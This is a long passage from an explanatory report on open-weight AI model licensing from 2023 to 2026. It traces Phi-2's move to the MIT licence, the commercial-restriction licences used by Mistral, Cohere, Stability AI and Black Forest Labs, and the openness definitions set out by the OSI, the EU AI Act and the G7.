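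One Hugging Face user guessed that Microsoft chose the research licence because the training data drew on copyrighted textbooks. Microsoft describes the data as a mixture of text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and filtered web pages. The GPT-3.5 text might also have been an obstacle, since the Alpaca team had cited OpenAI's ban on competing models as a reason to forbid commercial use. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and partner, and it later released the same weights under the MIT licence. If the data had been an obstacle, Microsoft must have resolved it within a few weeks or decided that it did not matter.

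The users' requests are another possible cause, and the timing fits, but Phi-1.5 makes this less certain. Microsoft put that model under a research licence on 11 September 2023, according to its *Commit History* (2023) for Phi-1.5. It later deleted the licence, as Hugging Face's *Commit History* records, and Microsoft's *Update LICENSE* shows MIT terms in place by 6 February 2024. If Microsoft had only been answering complaints about Phi-2, it would not have needed to change an older and weaker model as well. The changes look more like a decision about the whole Phi family, perhaps one planned from the start. A research licence is an easy default when a laboratory wants to publish before its lawyers have finished their review. This is a guess, and nothing Microsoft has published confirms it.

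### Old terms on copies

The change on Microsoft's page did not carry over to other people's copies. Each copy on Hugging Face has its own licence file and label, which only the uploader or someone they have authorised can change.

The uploader TheBloke had published compressed versions of Phi-2 that ran on modest computers, the smallest of them a 1.17-gigabyte file. Users noticed the outdated licence almost at once. eastriver (2024) proposed a correction in *Update LICENSE* on 6 January and closed the proposal the same day. On 9 January, willu proposed a correction to a second compressed version in *Microsoft Licence -> MIT*, which was still awaiting approval that November. manjunathshiva made the same request in *Change the license to MIT!* and got support from other users but no reply from TheBloke. In March 2026, more than two years after the change to MIT, TheBloke's *phi-2-GGUF* still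 listed the Microsoft Research License. SkunkworksAI's copy, *phi-2*, still showed the old licence in March 2025, when a request to change it to MIT had been open for about a year.

Other websites repeated the error. In May 2026 PromptLayer's *phi-2-GGUF* listed TheBloke's version under the research licence. In August AlphaNeural's *Phi-2* still carried Microsoft's original description, including a sentence about releasing the model "for research purposes only", which Microsoft has since removed from its own page. In June 2026 Baseten was still telling customers in *Microsoft* that Phi-2's licence did not allow commercial use. This is the most surprising case, because Baseten is a hosting company, and hosting companies gained more than most from the change.

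llmware corrected one of its two models and not the other. llmware's *Commit History* (2023) dates an edit to the description of its Phi-2 version to 6 January 2024, the day after Microsoft's change. llmware's *bling-phi-2-v0* now offers that model under Apache 2.0 for "enterprise automation", which the MIT licence permits as long as Microsoft's notice stays with the files. But llmware's *bling-phi-1_5b-v0*, its version of Phi-1.5, still told users in June 2025 that they could not use it "for any commercial purpose", more than a year after Microsoft had moved Phi-1.5 to MIT.

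A business that finds one of these copies probably has permission to use it. The rights in the weights, if there are any, belong mainly to Microsoft, and compressing a model adds little that anyone else could own. The MIT licence also allows modified copies. But a lawyer who checks only the label will reject the file, and the business may choose a worse model or pay for one. The business can avoid this by downloading Phi-2 from Microsoft and compressing it again, which doesn't take long for a model this small. Microsoft's Hugging Face page for the original showed 911,361 downloads in a single month in mid-2026, and Microsoft's Azure cloud catalogue also lists the model under MIT.

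An outdated licence label is much riskier when it is more permissive than the current licence. If Microsoft had moved from MIT to a research licence, people relying on old labels could have built products on newer versions of the model that the MIT licence no longer covered. Phi-2's licence changed in the opposite direction, so the outdated labels only made users more cautious than they had to be.

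### Later Phi models

Microsoft released the Phi-3 models under the MIT licence in April 2024 and Phi-3.5 under the same licence that August. Phi-4, like Phi-2, began under a research licence and moved to MIT soon afterwards. Microsoft first offered it on Azure in December 2024, then published the weights on Hugging Face under MIT in January 2025. It also used MIT for the Phi-4 reasoning models released later in 2025.

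Kornilova, in *What does Phi-4 tell us about Open Source licenses?*, explained what the licence allows businesses to do. A company can put Phi-4 in a commercial product and use text from it to train other models, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict for their own models. It can also give a fine-tuned version any name, unlike a developer who builds on Llama 3. Kornilova described this as fine-tuning "without attribution", a slight overstatement because anyone who passes on a copy of Phi-4 must still include Microsoft's copyright notice. Kornilova also cautioned that Phi-4 is not necessarily open source AI, even though its licence is an open source licence.

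## Free for research, paid for business: licences of 2024

Microsoft gave up the chance to charge for Phi-2 when it adopted the MIT licence in January 2024. It could easily afford to, since it earns its money from software and cloud services. Companies that mainly sold models had more to lose. During 2024 four of them, Mistral AI, Cohere, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, published the weights of strong models but kept some or all of the commercial rights for sale. Researchers and hobbyists could use the files for free, while businesses had to buy a commercial licence or pay to use the model on someone else's servers.

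### What each side gets

Mistral AI (2024) introduced the Mistral AI Non-Production License on 29 May and explained its reasons. It had released its first models under Apache 2.0 and was happy to see partners build "high-margin products" with them, but it wrote that this success sometimes failed to contribute to its own research and independence. A hosting company that sells access to an Apache model has to cover only its machines and staff, while the developer also has to recover the cost of training.

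Free downloads still help the developer. People who would never sign a contract to try a model will download it, and some later recommend it at work. Users also report bugs. After Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users quickly found that it drew many body poses badly, which Stability AI's *License Update* attributed to gaps in the training data. Registration also helps developers find customers. Stability AI asks small businesses that use its models commercially to fill in a form naming the models that interest them most, which gives it a list of firms that may one day be large enough to pay.

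The buyer can test the model on its own documents and machines before spending anything. It can then fine-tune the model and keep its data in-house, which a hosted service may not allow. These advantages depend on the free licence allowing businesses to run tests, and not all of the 2024 licences did.

### Mistral AI

Mistral AI first used the Non-Production License for Codestral, a model with 22 billion weights that writes computer code. Users could run it for testing, research, evaluation or personal purposes, but only outside live systems, and could not supply it to anyone in the course of business, even free of charge. In *Codestral*, Willison called the licence "extremely restrictive". The news site ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, reported that the licence also banned employees from using the model internally for a company's business activities.

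That ban excluded most of the people who might want a coding model. In the Hugging Face discussion *Can I use the model's output code to develop software*, nib12345, a company web developer, asked about using Codestral's code in a commercial website. The only reply quoted the licence's usage clause and advised staying away from the model. That clause covers the model and its derivatives but does not mention the code they produce, though ETCentric reported that the licence also prohibited commercial use of outputs. The difference hardly mattered for nib12345, who would have had to run Codestral at work to get the code.

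In July Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion weights, under its stricter Research License, which rules out commercial trials. A software company could therefore test Codestral on its own code before asking for a price, but could not test Mistral Large 2 that way if it hoped to build a product.

The developer of the writing app would have needed a commercial licence to charge for an app that ran Mistral Large 2 on its own machines. Mistral AI could grant or refuse that licence "in its sole discretion" and did not publish a price. The alternative, as Willison pointed out in *Mistral Large 2*, was to pay for Mistral AI's hosted version. That was simpler, but Mistral AI could decide when to end the service. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* gives a retirement date of 30 March 2025, eight months after the release, and its *Codestral* (2024) gives 16 June 2025 for the first Codestral.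 Researchers can still use both sets of weights. A business that had relied on the hosted version had to move to a newer model, find another authorised host or negotiate a licence for the old weights.

By late 2026 Mistral AI had largely returned to Apache 2.0. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* lists Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small 4 and the three Ministral 3 models under that licence. For some strong models the company instead uses a version of the MIT licence with a revenue limit, starting with Devstral 2, a coding model released in December 2025. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) shows a modified MIT licence on Mistral Medium 3.5 in September 2026.

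Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Devstral 2, gives no rights to a user whose company had worldwide revenue of more than $20 million in the preceding month. The writing app, with revenue of $5,000 a month, could charge freely and would only have to keep the notices. The limit also applies to every derivative of the model, whoever made it, so a large bank cannot avoid it by downloading a small firm's fine-tuned version.

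The test also counts the revenue of the user's employer. Read literally, it stops a programmer at a large company from using Devstral 2 for a hobby project at home. Because it counts only the previous month's revenue, a retailer that takes $15 million in most months and $40 million in December would lose its rights in January and regain them in February. The drafting is also careless, since the clause refers to a "restriction in (b)" and the licence has no paragraph (b).

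Mistral AI nevertheless called Devstral 2 "open-source and permissively licensed" in *Introducing* (2025). The Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2's licence discriminated between users, and the same objection applies to Devstral 2's. VentureBeat called the model "open-ish".

The permission may be worth less to a small firm than it seems. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that Devstral 2 needs at least four H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips, and that the hosted version costs $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. If each of the writing app's 500 subscribers sent 100,000 tokens and received 100,000 tokens a month, the hosted bill would be $120 a month.

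### Cohere

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, used an existing licence. In March 2024 it released the weights of Command R, a model with 35 billion parameters, under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence, and added its own list of prohibited uses. It released the larger Command R+ on the same terms in April.

Lawyers already knew the Creative Commons licence used for Command R, and it gave researchers more freedom than Microsoft had at first allowed with Phi-2. Researchers could publish fine-tuned versions of Command R for non-commercial purposes. But Creative Commons wrote its licences for works like songs and photographs, so they contain no rule about a model's output.

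The writing app could not have charged for Command R's corrections, because a $10 subscription is clearly directed towards payment. Its developer would have had to ask Cohere's sales team for a private quote or use the hosted version, which at launch cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. For the traffic described above, the hosted version would have cost about $100 a month.

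Cohere used the same licence for Command A, a larger model, in March 2025. It cannot withdraw those terms, so people who downloaded either model can still use it non-commercially in late 2026. A business still needs a separate agreement.

### Stability AI and the Civitai ban

Stability AI had let businesses use earlier versions of Stable Diffusion for free, and companies had grown up around them. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released on 12 June 2024, came under a non-commercial research licence and a paid Creator licence. The Creator licence cost from $20 a month, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024). A buyer qualified only if it earned under $1 million a year, had raised less than that from investors and had fewer than a million monthly users. A writing app within those limits could have charged subscribers for illustrations of their stories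 by paying at least $240 a year. A start-up that had raised $1.2 million would have needed an Enterprise licence even if it had earned nothing.

Users disliked the terms, and they also disliked the model because it produced mangled hands and bodies. On 17 June Civitai, a popular site for sharing modified versions of Stable Diffusion, temporarily banned every model based on Stable Diffusion 3 and every model trained on its images. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, argued that the licence gave Stability AI too much power over both kinds of model. In 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, Maier imagined a new owner buying the rights a year later and forcing creators to pay or take their models down. Stability AI's chief executive had left in March and the company had been short of money, so a change of owner was plausible.

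Kent Keirsey, founder of the image-generation company Invoke, accepted that Stability AI needed income but objected that people would not own the versions they had fine-tuned. Maier, Keirsey and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, then announced the Open Model Initiative to promote models under more open licences.

Stability AI published a new licence, the Community License, on 5 July, 23 days after the release and 18 days after the ban. It made commercial use free up to $1 million in annual revenue, and removed the limits on investment and user numbers and any cap on the number of images. Users own the derivative models they create, subject to Stability AI's rights in the original. The illustration button would now have required no fee, only registration and a credit to Stability AI.

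Stability AI said it had acted because the earlier commercial licence had caused "confusion and concern". Microsoft never gave as much explanation for Phi-2. New investors and a new chief executive had arrived at Stability AI in the meantime and may have wanted a fresh start anyway. Users also had unusual leverage, because older versions of Stable Diffusion could still be used on generous terms and Civitai controlled a site where many people looked for models.

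Stability AI did not concede Maier's main point. Its licence still counts a model trained on another model's output as a derivative work, so someone who trains a model on Stable Diffusion 3 images remains bound by the terms. Stability AI also forbids using its models to create a "foundational" model. On its licensing page, it assures hobbyists that this means a new architecture and not a fine-tuned version, but the licence does not include that definition.

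The Community License also requires users to follow an acceptable use policy that Stability AI can update. In July 2025 Stability AI added a ban on sexually explicit content to that policy, which restricted what businesses could do with its models even though the licence itself didn't change. Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its image generator, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

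In late 2026 the limit is still $1 million. It applies to the Stable Diffusion 3.5 models and newer audio models, and larger businesses pay a price Stability AI sets for each customer.

### Black Forest Labs

Researchers who had worked on Stable Diffusion launched Black Forest Labs in August 2024 with FLUX.1, a family of image generators. The company released one version, FLUX.1 [dev], under a non-commercial licence that kept commercial use of the model for itself but let users sell the images they generated.

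The permission to sell pictures does not cover running the model for a commercial purpose. A hobbyist who makes a poster for fun and later gets an offer for it can probably accept. An illustrator who runs FLUX.1 [dev] every day to fill paid orders is using the model commercially, regardless of the rights to each picture. The rules on selling pictures and using the model are easiest to apply when one person makes the picture and another uses it, as when a magazine prints a hobbyist's work.

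In June 2025 Black Forest Labs dropped the sentence about commercial use of pictures from version 1.1 of the licence. Dodome, a Hugging Face user, noticed in the thread *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line* that the model's page still listed this use as allowed, and asked whether freelancers could go on selling their work. Another user went through the new text clause by clause and concluded that the restrictions were probably not meant to cover pictures, but that the company needed better lawyers. Black Forest Labs did not reply in the thread. Version 2.1 again allows users to sell pictures.

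The illustration button would clearly have needed a commercial licence, because the app itself would have run the model for paying subscribers. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025) put the fee at $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each further image. That is $11,988 a year, about a fifth of the app's $60,000 revenue, for a single feature. A studio could pay less, because from April 2025 customers on Invoke's higher plans could add commercial rights to FLUX for $30 per user (Invoke, 2025).

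By late 2026 Black Forest Labs had divided these rights further. Its *Frontier models you can customize* lists a Builder licence for a firm's own marketing and internal work, a Platform licence for software that makes images for its users, and a Professional licence for agencies with named clients. The writing app would need the Platform licence. Black Forest Labs also sells the right to train models on FLUX pictures for an agreed purpose, one of the few uses of the pictures that the free licence forbids.

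Black Forest Labs released its newest downloadable model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, in October 2026 under the FLUX Kommunity License (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026), and all three paid plans include it. The writing app could avoid the fee by using FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, the version under Apache 2.0.

### Paying for open weights

Depending on the licence, the writing app would pay between nothing and a fifth of its revenue for commercial rights. In two cases, its developer would have to ask for the price.

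| Model and terms | May the app charge under the public licence? | What the developer must do | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | No | Negotiate a licence or use a hosted version | Licence price not published |
| Command R (2024) | No | Negotiate a licence or use a hosted version | Licence price not published |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, June 2024 | No | Buy a Creator licence | From $20 a month |
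| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, since July 2024 | Yes, up to $1 million a year | Register and credit Stability AI | Free up to the limit |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | No | Buy a commercial licence | $999 a month in 2025 |
| Devstral 2 (2025) | Yes, up to $20 million a month | Keep the notices | Free up to the limit |

Developers defend these licences by saying that commercial sales pay for models they would otherwise keep closed. There is some evidence for this. Mistral AI offered its first Large model, in February 2024, only as a hosted service, and released the weights of Large 2 once it had a licence that protected its sales. An article in The Decoder said Stability AI was probably holding back the largest version of Stable Diffusion 3 because it needed the money. In October 2024, with the Community License in place, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5, which included a model of the same size.

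Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which counts against the defence that a research-only licence was the only way to make its largest models public. The company may have found other income by then, or decided that the stricter licence drove away too many users.

Most of the money probably comes from a few large customers. The research firm Sacra estimates that Black Forest Labs' contracts with platforms are worth about $300 million in total, including $140 million from Meta. At $999 a month, the writing app would pay the company about $12,000 a year. If large customers pay for the training, a developer loses little by letting small ones use the model for free. This may be why Stability AI and later Mistral AI chose revenue limits over a general ban on commercial use.

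Small firms complained that they could not plan around terms negotiated case by case. The objection was fair for Mistral Large 2 and Command R, because a firm that does not know the fee cannot set its own prices, and one that might be refused a licence cannot safely start building. Stability AI's licensing page says that turning away enterprise customers would go against the company's goals, which is reassuring but does not guarantee a licence. Published prices and revenue limits addressed much of the complaint, since the developer of the writing app can read both before writing any code.

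The difficulty now comes when a firm grows. Once its app passes $1 million in revenue, it has to ask Stability AI for a price, and by then it has built its product on the model and would find it hardest to give up. Paying customers face risks too. Under the European terms that Black Forest Labs revised in August 2026, a customer must report how many images it makes, and must delete a model if the company tells it to, even while it is still paying.

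A developer whose licence terms make it hard for customers to plan also risks losing them to a rival. Meta released Llama 3.1 the day before Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2, and nearly any business could use Llama 3.1 without asking permission. In Mistral AI's own tests, its model beat the largest Llama model at code and mathematics, but a small company that chose Llama knew from the start that it would owe no licence fee.

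## Permissive releases and official definitions of openness, 2024 to 2026

A small company that chose Llama over Mistral Large 2 in 2024 avoided a licence fee but still had to accept Meta's conditions. From January 2025 it could choose strong models with almost no conditions, as DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google released models under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. Around the same time, the Open Source Initiative, the European Commission and the governments of the G7 defined what an "open" model is. Their definitions differ, and in Europe whether a model counts as open affects its developer's legal duties.

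### Strong models under MIT and Apache 2.0

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its language model V3 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but banned certain purposes. Within a month, in January 2025, it chose the MIT licence for R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on mathematics and coding tests. Investors had assumed that such models needed enormous spending on chips. The chipmaker NVIDIA lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value 33 days after V3 came out, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk.

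DeepSeek also told users they could distil R1. Meta had banned distillation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and OpenAI's terms restricted distillation of its models. A start-up could put 50,000 legal questions to R1, fine-tune a small model on the answers and sell the result without asking permission.

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that these distilled models carry both the MIT licence and the base model's licence. A company that uses a Llama-based version must still follow Meta's terms, including the 700 million-user threshold, just as Alpaca's users had to follow LLaMA's.

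In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger has about 117 billion weights, and the smaller, with about 21 billion, can run on a good home computer. Unlike OpenAI's terms for its hosted models, Apache 2.0 does not ban using a model's output to build competing models. If gpt-oss had existed in 2023, Stanford's team could have used it to generate Alpaca's 52,000 examples, fine-tuned it on them and allowed commercial use, unless its own safety concerns had stopped it.

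From 2024, Google published its Gemma models under its own terms. Businesses could use them commercially, but anyone who passed on a copy or a fine-tuned version had to bind the recipient to Google's list of prohibited uses. Google also reserved the right to restrict any use it thought broke the rules. In 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead. The developer of the writing app could have charged subscribers under either set of terms. But if the developer sells a version of the model fine-tuned on legal letters, the sales contract no longer has to include Google's rules.

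RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and the companies that use permissive licences mostly earn their money elsewhere. Google and Meta can pay for models out of advertising, and Google can also use them to attract cloud customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, have no comparable income and depend on investors and state support. RedMonk suggests that uncertainty about income may explain why some developers have tightened their terms. Moonshot chose a stricter licence for Kimi K3 than for K2. Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under Apache 2.0 but restricted commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion.

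### Counting licences

Permissive licences are the most common kind on Hugging Face, though their share depends on how they are counted. Chae and colleagues classed 307 of the site's 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026, or 61.4%, as permissive. Of these, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT. The other 21 included ten models under an NVIDIA licence and one under a Falcon licence with its own list of prohibited uses, so the share under a conventional open source licence is closer to 58%. A further 75 models had no explicit licence.

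The count gives every model equal weight, however many people downloaded it. Qwen models make up 96 of the 500, so a decision by Alibaba alone could move the total by almost a fifth. The count also predates Gemma 4, and the 17 Gemma models on the list still carried Google's old terms.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, analysed a much larger set of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face in May 2025 and reported almost the same figure, 61.5%, for open source licences. But this must be a share of only the almost 650,000 models that had a licence, because 61.5% of all the models would be more than a million. About 400,000 models therefore had an open source licence, less than a quarter of the total. Another 12.1% of the licensed models had use restrictions.

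The million or so models without a licence are not free for anyone to use. Many are probably experiments that their makers never expected a business to want, but a company that wanted one would have no written permission to use it.

McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could build a licence from a menu of use restrictions. People created just over 300 licences there in 14 months, and chose the research-only type more often than the types that allowed wider use. These developers had gone looking for restrictions, so they do not represent developers in general. But their choices show that research-only terms still appealed to small projects after many large companies had dropped them.

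### The Open Source Initiative's test

A model needs a permissive licence to count as open source AI, but the licence alone is not enough. Since the late 1990s, the Open Source Initiative has judged software licences by its Open Source Definition, which does not allow a licence to discriminate against any person, group or "field of endeavor". A non-commercial clause and a ban on military use therefore both violate the definition, whatever the developer's motives.

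A programmer can use source code to see how ordinary software works and change it, but a model's weights do not show how the developer produced them. The Open Source Initiative therefore published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must still describe it.

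Phi-2's first licence allowed only non-commercial research, did not clearly permit changes to the model and banned sharing. Outsiders could not fully study the model either, because Microsoft had not released the training data or the training code. The MIT licence, which Microsoft adopted in January 2024, lets businesses use, modify and share Phi-2 with almost no restrictions. The model still does not meet the Open Source AI Definition, because Microsoft has not published the training code, the training data or a detailed description of the data.

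Llama also fails the definition because its licence has a user threshold and a list of prohibited uses, as the Initiative had already said of Llama 2. Meta also withholds the Llama 4 licence from people and companies based in the European Union. Llama would fail the definition even without these terms, because Meta has not published the training data.

Many businesses publicly defended open-weight models in the summer of 2026, when officials in Washington floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. In September, the Open Source Initiative published Katie Steen-James's response, *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). Steen-James accepted the practical benefits of open weights, but argued that they give only some of the four freedoms, "and only to a certain degree". Steen-James illustrated the difference with Olmo, a language model that the research institute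 Ai2 has released with its training data and intermediate versions. Researchers added new facts to that data and watched the model memorise and forget them during training, an experiment that nobody outside Microsoft could repeat on Phi-2.

The example makes a good case for open source AI in research. The case is weaker for businesses, since the developer of a writing app could fine-tune the model, charge subscribers and keep the profits without seeing the training data. The data might still help the developer judge whether the model is likely to reproduce passages from published novels.

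### Too strict, too loose

Michael Dolan, who runs legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects, thinks a strict rule on training data would prevent open distribution altogether. He told TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that developers often use data they have no right to share. Of the 68 models Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk surveyed in May 2026, 40 were not closed, and none of those counted as open source AI. A business cannot use a definition to choose between well-known models if none of them meets it.

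The objection applies less to the final definition than to earlier proposals, because the final one accepts a detailed description of any data that a developer cannot share. Publishing that description can still be awkward, particularly for a company that expects authors to sue over the books it trained on. But Olmo shows that a developer can meet the definition if it chooses its data with the definition in mind.

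Other critics think the Initiative conceded too much. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are still strong arguments for treating training data as the equivalent of source code. On that view, a description of the data cannot replace the data itself. For example, someone who wanted to retrain a model without a set of offensive websites would need the data.

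Chae and colleagues object to a different part of the Initiative's approach, its ban on limits by field of use. They think open-weight models need rules against dangerous uses and that the common open source licences leave no room for them. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept further terms. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen alongside Apache 2.0, but the policy conflicts with the licence and isn't mentioned on the models' pages. A user who has read only the licence could reasonably rely on the licence. Chae and colleagues propose licences written for open-weight models that include the use restrictions.

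A ban on building weapons and a ban on commercial use can both disqualify a model from being open source, but they affect ordinary businesses very differently. A dentist's booking service, for example, would be unaffected by the weapons ban but could not use a model that bans commercial use. The Open Source Initiative can reply that any list of forbidden purposes is something every user has to check, and that developers can lengthen it later, as Stability AI did when it banned sexually explicit content.

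Much of the argument is over the term "open source", which Microsoft applied to Phi-2 and Mistral AI to Devstral 2 despite the models' commercial limits. Fontana advises companies not to accept the term unless the weights have an open source licence, and says the custom licences are hard to interpret and so unclearly drafted that they create legal risk. A purchasing manager who sees "open source" may skip the legal review that would have found the revenue limit, leaving the customer with the risk while the developer benefits from the term's goodwill.

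### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's openness has legal consequences. The Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that put models capable of many different tasks on the European market. A provider must normally keep technical documentation ready for regulators and give information about the model to businesses that build on it. It must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

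Cooley explains that providers of open source models are exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the ones on copyright and the training summary. The law's drafters reasoned that an open release already gives other businesses much of what they need but does not necessarily reveal the training data or how the developer handled copyright.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An open licence does not make a powerful model less dangerous, and the drafters noted that the Act's safeguards may be harder to apply after an open release.

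The law does not define an open source licence in much detail, so the Commission filled the gap in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's summary. The Commission gives four examples of licence terms that forfeit the exemption:

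- a limit to non-commercial or research-only use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that start once a product reaches a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Phi-2's first licence contained the first two restrictions on the Commission's list. Llama's licence does not qualify for the exemption because it has a user threshold, and Mistral AI's research licence and the FLUX.1 [dev] licence do not qualify because they forbid commercial use. The list mentions users and not revenue, but licences with revenue limits, such as $1 million at Stability AI and $20 million at Mistral AI, probably do not qualify either, because a company above the limit needs a separate commercial agreement. A provider that loses the exemption can still release its model but has to write the documentation.

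The Commission's criteria are less strict than the Open Source Initiative's in two ways. The Commission accepts restrictions that protect public safety, security or fundamental rights if they are proportionate and do not discriminate, so a developer might be able to ban weapons work and keep the exemption. It also requires only the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, not the training data or training code. A model under the MIT licence can therefore qualify for the exemption and still fail the Open Source AI Definition.

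Phi-2 would probably fall outside these rules. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Microsoft trained Phi-2's 2.7 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a common estimate of six calculations per weight per token gives about 2.3 × 10²², roughly a quarter of the threshold. Fine-tuning a larger model on legal letters would not make the writing app's developer a provider, because the change would have to take more than a third of the calculations used to train the original model.

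The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining providers a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

US rules depend less on the licence. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ calculations. Cooley adds that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly leave out open-weight models.

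### The G7's four labels

The digital ministers of the G7 countries agreed on a non-binding shared vocabulary for describing openness in AI in Paris on 29 May 2026. They described openness as a spectrum and asked people to state what a developer has released instead of calling a model "open" (G7, 2026). Staff of the Open Source Initiative helped draft the text over three months. It closely follows the Initiative's definition but has a stricter rule on data, under which a developer may withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

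| G7 label | What the developer releases | Licence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, all training data | Open source | Probably Olmo |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with a description of any data it is impossible to share | Open source | A model trained partly on confidential hospital records |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and code for running the model | Open source | Phi-2 since January 2024, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss |
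| Weights Available AI | Weights and code for running the model | Restricted | Phi-2 in December 2023, Llama 4, Mistral Large 2 |

The G7's label "Open Weights AI" is narrower than the everyday term "open-weight model", which includes Llama. Under the G7's labels, Llama is "Weights Available AI". When O'Grady sorted 40 models by these labels, half were "Open Weights AI" and half were "Weights Available AI". Restrictions were therefore more common among the models RedMonk follows than among the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, perhaps because developers of new and prominent models have more reason to protect sales.

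The lowest label is the least useful to a business because it covers models with very different commercial terms. BLOOM and Mistral Large 2 both carry it, but BLOOM's licence allows commercial use except for a list of harmful purposes, while companies need a separate agreement to use Mistral Large 2 for profit. The developer of the writing app could build on BLOOM immediately, but could not learn this from the label alone. The ministers ask anyone who calls a model open to say whether restrictions apply, which helps only if people follow the advice.

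### OpenMDW

MIT and Apache 2.0 were drafted for software, but many AI releases combine weights, code, documentation and data. The Linux Foundation has tried to make permissive terms fit these releases better. Dolan also doubts that copyright protects weights, telling TechTarget that a file of them looks like "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it". This doubt matters less for permissive licences, because if copyright doesn't protect weights, people don't need a copyright licence to use them.

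The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of its OpenMDW licence on 28 May, a year after the first version. One short text covers everything in the package and grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. People who pass on the model must keep the licence and the notices. The licence places no restrictions on the model's output, so users can sell it or train competing models on it. For the writing app, these terms are as generous as the MIT licence's and clearer.

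NVIDIA announced on the same day that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families. In 2023 it had limited its Prismer model to research or evaluation. It now lists OpenMDW for its Nemotron 3 language models, Cosmos 3, Ising and the Alpamayo driving models, but still lists Isaac GR00T, one of the four families, under older terms.

Few other developers have followed so far. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a blog post for the licence project, counted 48 releases from 12 groups of publishers at the end of August, 30 of them from NVIDIA. The count left out copies and compressed versions, which would have inflated the total. Where a model's page and its licence file gave different licences, as with one model from the Chinese research institute BAAI, the count relied on the licence file.

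The Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative on 13 August to approve OpenMDW as an open source licence. Dolan (2026) argued in *For Approval* that it met the Open Source Definition because it did not exclude any person or field of use. Much of the discussion concerned a different clause, under which anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Under Apache 2.0's narrower version, a person who sues over patents loses only the patent permission.

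Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who took part in the review, objected in *For Approval* (2026) that the clause could make "a completely non-culpable party" give up a claim. Suppose a programmer publishes a small tool under the MIT licence, and a company includes it in an OpenMDW release but removes the programmer's name, in breach of the MIT licence. If the programmer uses the model and sues over the removal, they lose the right to use the model. The developer of the writing app could face the same problem if they wrote a novel, found it in a model's training data and joined a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes copyright.

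Dolan replied that the Open Source Definition contains no rule about lawsuits, and that the Initiative had approved licences with broad clauses of this kind before. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, answered that earlier approvals do not bind the Initiative, which can reject a licence that fails to "provide software freedom" even if it breaks no specific rule. Fontana had already told TechTarget that there was no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0. By early September the discussion had passed 90 messages, and RedMonk thought the objections might cause the application to fail.

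The decision could change how people describe NVIDIA's models, because the G7 refers readers to the Initiative's list of open source licences. If the Initiative rejects OpenMDW, Nemotron 3 could get the same label as Phi-2 in December 2023, "Weights Available AI", even though any business may use Nemotron 3 commercially and NVIDIA publishes training data with it.

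## Whether licence terms are followed and can be enforced

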